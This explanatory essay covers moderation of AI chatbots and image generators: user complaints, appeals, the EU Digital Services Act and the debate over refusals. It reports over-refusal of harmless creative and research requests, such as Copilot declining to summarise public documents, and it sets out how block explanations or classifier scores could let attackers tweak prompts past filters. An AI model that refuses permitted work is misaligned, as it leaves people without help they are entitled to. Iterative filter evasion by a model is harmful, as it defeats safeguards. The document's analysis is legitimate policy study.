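For the second half of the study, Gao and colleagues searched seven Reddit forums in October 2024 for words such as "censor", "filter" and "appeal". The forums covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Midjourney, Perplexity and the image generator in Microsoft's Copilot. Of the 5,185 posts they found, 1,123 concerned moderation of creative work, and they analysed a random 130 of these along with 3,839 comments.

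Users of all six tools gave examples of malicious requests that were blocked, such as attempts to make pornography, scams or hate speech. Users of three tools said they were glad of the blocking. One was relieved that nobody could have made fake sexual pictures this way when that user was a teenager. Gao and colleagues conclude that moderation was generally effective against malicious requests, but Reddit posts are weak evidence for this, because people who have found a way to get forbidden pictures may prefer not to mention it.

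The failures that users described were more varied.

| Failure | Tools, out of 6 | Example from the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking harmless prompts | 5 | The word "headshot" in a request for a portrait |
| Inconsistent decisions | 5 | Batman marrying Catwoman failed, Nightwing marrying Starfire worked |
| Ignoring the creative context | 6 | Filters flagged horror and fantasy stories as violent |
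| Unclear explanations | 5 | ChatGPT did not know why one of four fox sketches was blocked |
| Unclear published rules | 3 | A rule on nudity left a Midjourney user unsure about male torsos |
| Poor support for appeals | 3 | One user waited five months to recover an account |

The numbers are counts of tools for which the researchers found a complaint, not of how often the failure happened. Searching for "censor" also makes complaints more likely to turn up, and only seven posts in the collection were about Perplexity.

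Some users asked the chatbot for a reason and got nonsense. Others worried about what a block might lead to. One believed that each bad word counted towards a hidden limit that ended in a ban. Another kept thinking of pictures to try, became afraid of triggering a warning, and eventually stopped using the tool. The last case is a single anecdote, but this kind of self-censorship does not show up in chat logs.

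Gao and colleagues recommend that a notice identify both the rule and the stage at which the request failed. Users who know the stage can better decide what to do next. Sending the same prompt again may work if an output filter caught a picture that happened to come out gory, but not if an input filter matched a banned word.

They also recommend "soft moderation" when a block is likely to be a mistake, in which the tool would mask the result, attach a warning or generate a modified version. Users can see a mask or a warning, but they may not know that a result was modified unless the tool discloses it. Without that disclosure, modification is a form of hidden prompt rewriting.

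### Reporting a mistaken block in 2026

Several companies now let users report wrongful blocks, but these reports mostly serve as feedback on the filter, not as appeals. Runway, the video and image company, revised its rules in November 2026. gen-ai.news' *Closing the Gap Between Policy and Practice* (2026) reports that Runway now expressly permits sword fights, gunfights and horror in fiction, but keeps firm limits on material such as sexualised images of minors and graphic gore without context. Runway also introduced a more structured way for users to report permitted work that its filters block and prohibited material that they miss.

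Runway changed its written rules partly to match what its systems already allowed, so the change may have affected the text more than the filters. The clearer text still helps, because a film-maker whose sword fight is blocked can now point to a sentence that permits it and show that the block is a mistake by Runway's own standard.

By April, Runway already had a feedback button. Runway's *How can I provide feedback* tells users to press the button on the error message, confirm, then modify their inputs and try again. Staff review the feedback and use it to improve the system. Users who complain therefore still have to reword their requests, and any correction helps later users. According to Runway's *Why is my input getting content moderated?*, support staff cannot exempt an account, project or topic from moderation, whatever the user intends to make.

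OpenAI offers something similar in Playground, a page where developers try out its models. OpenAI acknowledges in *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* that its checks may flag safe text, and asks users to click a thumbs-down icon next to the warning.

Users can report a mistaken block only if they know that a filter blocked their request. Luma AI's *What is the Generation Failed error and do my credits get refunded?* explains that the company's video generator shows the message "generation failed" both when the service breaks down and when a filter blocks a request. Users therefore have to guess whether waiting or rewording the request might help.

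Users can know that a request was blocked and still not understand why. In *Nano Banana Pro in Flow*, a July 2026 post on Google's developer forum, a subscriber reported that a prompt for a portrait of a smiling woman on a white background worked, but that prompts for a smiling woman holding a notebook and a farmer in a wheat field were rejected with a message that they "might violate our policies". The subscriber had tried shorter prompts, new projects and a private browser window, which are sensible ways to deal with a technical fault but don't help with a filter.

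Adobe's generator gave one customer slightly more information. The customer wrote in *Unfair Content Flag & Loss of Credits for Ketchup Image Generation* (2025) that the generator had flagged a picture of a laughing person inside a cyclone of ketchup for "gore". The word suggested that the system had mistaken the ketchup for blood, even though the customer had made it nearly orange to prevent that.

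The customer also complained of losing credits, as did a Google user in *Omni Flash video generation is currently not usable*, who reported paying 30 credits for a blocked scene of a porcelain statue in an orbital museum. Luma returns the credits for failed generations. A refund corrects part of the error without anyone having to decide whether the block was justified. It also makes wrongful blocks cost the provider something, which gives it a small reason to reduce them.

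### Appeals against suspensions

Users are more likely to get a formal appeal when they lose their whole account. Runway's *Trust & Safety* gives suspended users an email address for appeals. But a slow appeal can be nearly as harmful as having no appeal. One user who waited five months said that people could lose their accounts over innocent mistakes.

Developers face an additional problem because they answer for their customers' prompts. Runway warns in its *Content Moderation System* that it will suspend accounts that send too many blocked requests, and advises developers to add their own moderation first if they need to. If an app sent 20,000 harmless requests a day and Runway wrongly blocked 0.5% of them, the developer would accumulate 100 blocks a day. A developer worried about suspension might then install a stricter filter, which would reject some requests that Runway would have accepted.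 Customers would need to complain about those rejections to the developer rather than to Runway.

### What published counts leave out

Users can't tell whether their case is typical, so outsiders depend partly on providers' figures. Before the 2024 US presidential election, ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates, according to a CNBC report that Gao and colleagues cite. The figure shows that a control was active, but not how many people sent those requests, how many other requests succeeded, or how many of the rejected ones were for harmless cartoons.

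Counts of successful appeals are more informative but easy to misread. If a provider blocks 100,000 requests, users appeal 1,000 of the blocks, and reviewers reverse 400, the reversal rate is 40%. The error rate across all blocks could be far lower, because people mostly appeal when they believe they are right. It could also be higher if the people with the best cases gave up and switched to another tool.

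A provider could estimate the share of blocks that are mistakes by having reviewers check a random sample. If 200 of 1,000 sampled blocks were mistakes, the true share would probably lie between about 17.5% and 22.5%. Random sampling works badly for misses because they are rare among the requests that pass. In the invented service described earlier, which received 10 million prompts a day and missed 500 violations, a random sample of 1,000 passed prompts would most likely contain none of them. Finding misses requires people who deliberately search for them, which is one reason outside testing matters even when a provider publishes honest figures.

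### The Digital Services Act and a private rejection

The EU's Digital Services Act gives social media users rights that would fill several of these gaps. If a platform such as X removes someone's picture of a battle, it has to give its reasons, including the rule it relied on and whether it used automated means. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. One Midjourney user in the Reddit study appealed and got an automatic reply saying that "our AI moderator" thought the prompt probably broke the rules. A social media platform that handled complaints this way would have trouble complying with the Act.

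These rights probably don't apply when a chatbot declines to make the picture. The duty to give reasons applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide, and it arises when the host restricts that information or suspends the service or the account. A rejected request leaves no picture to restrict, and the model, not the user, would have made it. The duty to hear complaints is narrower and applies only to online platforms, which also distribute users' material to the public.

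The counterargument is that parts of ChatGPT look like hosting, because users provide their prompts and photographs and the service saves their conversations. This argument is strongest when OpenAI suspends a user's account because of an uploaded photograph or stops a user from sharing a conversation publicly.

| Duty under the Act | Who has it | Effect on a private rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Explain content restrictions in the terms | All intermediary services | Makes the rule public, but gives no notice of a decision |
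| Give reasons for a restriction | Hosting services | Probably none, though a suspension may qualify |
| Hear complaints | Online platforms | Probably none |
| Assess risks, undergo audits, give researchers data | Very large platforms and search engines | No remedy for the user, but outsiders can examine the pattern |

The last row has become important for ChatGPT, which the Commission designated a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that no AI chatbot had received such a classification before. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, above the threshold of 45 million. The stricter duties do not bind OpenAI yet. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT,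 Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* gives the deadline as January 2027.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, had argued for this classification three years earlier. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT was then about to gain web access. Since 2024, both the Commission and OpenAI, in its transparency reports, have treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties for search engines.

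The designation rests on search, so it is unclear how far it covers the rest of the product. OpenAI could argue that blocking a painting has nothing to do with web search. The Commission could answer that people use one chat window for both, and that a filter that blocks a question about a massacre limits what they can find out. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many such questions to be settled only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

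Being classed as a search engine does not by itself give ChatGPT's users a right to know why OpenAI blocked a request or a procedure for complaining about it. The designation therefore helps people who study blocking more than it helps those users.

### Researchers, auditors and testers

Under the Act, researchers at independent institutions can apply for data from a designated service to study systemic risks, which include harm to freedom of expression. They apply through the regulator in the country where the company is established, which would be Ireland for OpenAI because its EU company is Irish.

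This access could reveal what outside audits cannot. Greene and colleagues, for example, couldn't tell which control point had caused OpenAI's inconsistent blocks. A sample of blocked prompts, with the filter's category and score for each, would show this. But it would also contain private conversations, and OpenAI could ask the regulator to amend a request that threatened its security or trade secrets. A sample without the wording of the prompts would be easier to release, but nobody could use it to judge whether a block was mistaken.

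The Act also requires designated services to pay for an independent audit every year. Each company chooses its own auditor, subject to rules on conflicts of interest. Auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing risks and taking reasonable measures against them. A company whose filter blocks many history lessons could therefore still pass if it had identified the problem and could defend its response.

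People who test these systems without the provider's help take a legal risk. The providers of all 14 tools studied by Gao and colleagues prohibited users from getting around restrictions, which is what a researcher tries to do when checking whether a safeguard can be beaten. Ordinary audits can also look suspicious. Greene and colleagues sent OpenAI 400 prompts a week, which produced about 68 blocks a week. A provider that suspends accounts for repeated blocks could have ended the study before the election.

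Providers could remove much of this risk by promising not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith, keep any dangerous results confidential and report what they find. It would be better for an independent body, such as a university panel, to decide who qualifies, because a provider could exclude its critics. A company's promise cannot protect testers from criminal law, so tests for child abuse images need permission of the kind the UK has introduced.

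### Refusals as private censorship

Critics disagree about whether providers should block so much. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes refusals as a new form of censorship. El Touny asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise two public documents on the use of AI in the Gaza war: a think tank's report and a magazine article about an Israeli system called Lavender. Copilot declined, citing "blocked content", and declined again when El Touny repeated the request before submitting the paper. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all provided summaries.

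El Touny argues that AI companies refuse controversial requests to protect themselves from lawsuits and bad publicity, without considering what the user needs. El Touny compares these refusals with the censors of ancient Rome, the Catholic Church's index of prohibited books and the US military's control over reporters embedded with its troops. In those earlier cases, the people in charge said they were protecting morals or security, and they decided what the public could know.

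Mike Masnick rejects this use of the word. In a July 2026 piece on Techdirt's *Trust & safety* page about US visa bans for people who work in content moderation, he argued that only governments, or those acting at their behest, can censor protected speech, and that private parties choosing what to carry are exercising their own right of association. He was defending moderation by online platforms, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a chatbot, because the company's own product writes the words.

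Masnick's definition helps separate cases that call for different remedies. If a state requires a chatbot to avoid discussing a massacre, as China's rules may, that is censorship on either view, and citizens have a complaint against the state. If Microsoft chooses to avoid the subject, users can go to a competitor, as El Touny did. But El Touny asks what happens to someone whose country or employer allows only Copilot. For that person, the refusal is a barrier to knowledge whether or not it counts as censorship.

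The Copilot case is weak evidence of a policy. It involved two documents on one subject, and "blocked content" could refer to a filter, a refusal or a restriction on opening the source. Copilot gave more detail when El Touny pressed it, but a chatbot's account of its own refusal is unreliable. El Touny could only guess why the content was blocked, and better notice would have settled this.

El Touny accepts that refusals are necessary when someone has malicious aims, and makes six recommendations for other cases. Users would help to shape refusals by choosing between pairs of replies, and parents would consent to thresholds at which the system notifies them about a child's use. Models would adapt their tone to the user, offer partial answers, and give a short reason with any mandatory refusal. People who need sensitive material for research could opt into identity or age checks. These checks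 would suit a university historian better than the users El Touny worries about most, who already live under censorship and would have to attach their names to their questions.

### Limits before anything exists

Just Security's article on the Grok scandal, *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction*, makes the opposite case. It argues that older platform rules assumed users made the content and platforms hosted it, so a platform could remove a bad post and punish its author. When Grok itself makes the image in response to a trivial prompt, removal comes after the harm, and moderators have to chase each new picture while the tool produces more.

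On this view, regulators should treat the ability to make such images as a product defect. Blocking prompts only in the countries that complain is inadequate, because someone elsewhere can make a picture of a woman in Britain and it can circulate there within minutes. The article also argues that a tool's legitimate uses are no defence if the harmful use is foreseeable and severe, and proportionate controls could reduce it. It points out that nobody may sell consumer products containing explosives just because explosives have legitimate uses.

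The argument is hard to rebut for sexual images of real people, because an appeal does little for the person shown once strangers have seen the image. The article attributes regulators' speed in the Grok case to an existing consensus that such images are harmful. But it also suggests similar scrutiny for tools that can produce targeted disinformation, malware or instructions for dangerous substances. For these, the consensus is weaker or the line is harder to draw, since a disinformation filter, for example, requires a decision about what is false.

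The comparison with explosives also supports a milder conclusion than the article draws. Many countries allow the public to buy fireworks, but limit their power and who may buy them, and reserve the larger ones for licensed operators. The equivalent for AI tools would be graded access of the sort Anthropic offers through Mythos, which would make it more important to decide fairly who gets access.

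### Whether explanations help people misuse a tool

An attacker can use a provider's explanation of a block to write a better prompt, which gives providers a security reason to say little. Anthropic relied on a version of this argument when it first hid some of Fable 5's limits. The argument conflicts with a recommendation by Gao and colleagues that any provider blocking particular words should publish the complete list.

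A vague notice only partly protects a list of banned words. If one word in a 16-word prompt is banned, a user can identify it in four attempts by testing half of the remaining words each time. Honest users have to test their prompts the same way. One ChatGPT user complained of having to redo a message ten times to find out what had triggered the filter, which used up much of a limited allowance of messages. Publishing the list would spare everyone this testing, but it would also show attackers banned words they had not thought of and slang the provider had missed.

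Showing users an exact classifier score with each block could help attackers get past the filter. An attacker could change a phrase, see the score fall from 0.58 to 0.54, and continue in the same direction until the prompt passed. Naming only the category would reveal much less. Yet OpenAI already lets developers request moderation scores alongside a generated response. The filters that guard ChatGPT may differ from the model that supplies those scores, so this doesn't prove that publishing ChatGPT's filter scores would be safe, but it weakens any claim that platforms can't tell ordinary users anything.

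How much a provider explains about a block could depend on what someone would gain by evading the filter. If a history writer's request for a painting of a battle is blocked, the provider could say that the corpses triggered the filter, not the cannon, because the worst result of evasion is a gorier painting. If someone asks how to make a pathogen spread more easily, the provider could say that a rule on biological weapons applied and explain how to appeal, without revealing which phrase triggered the block.
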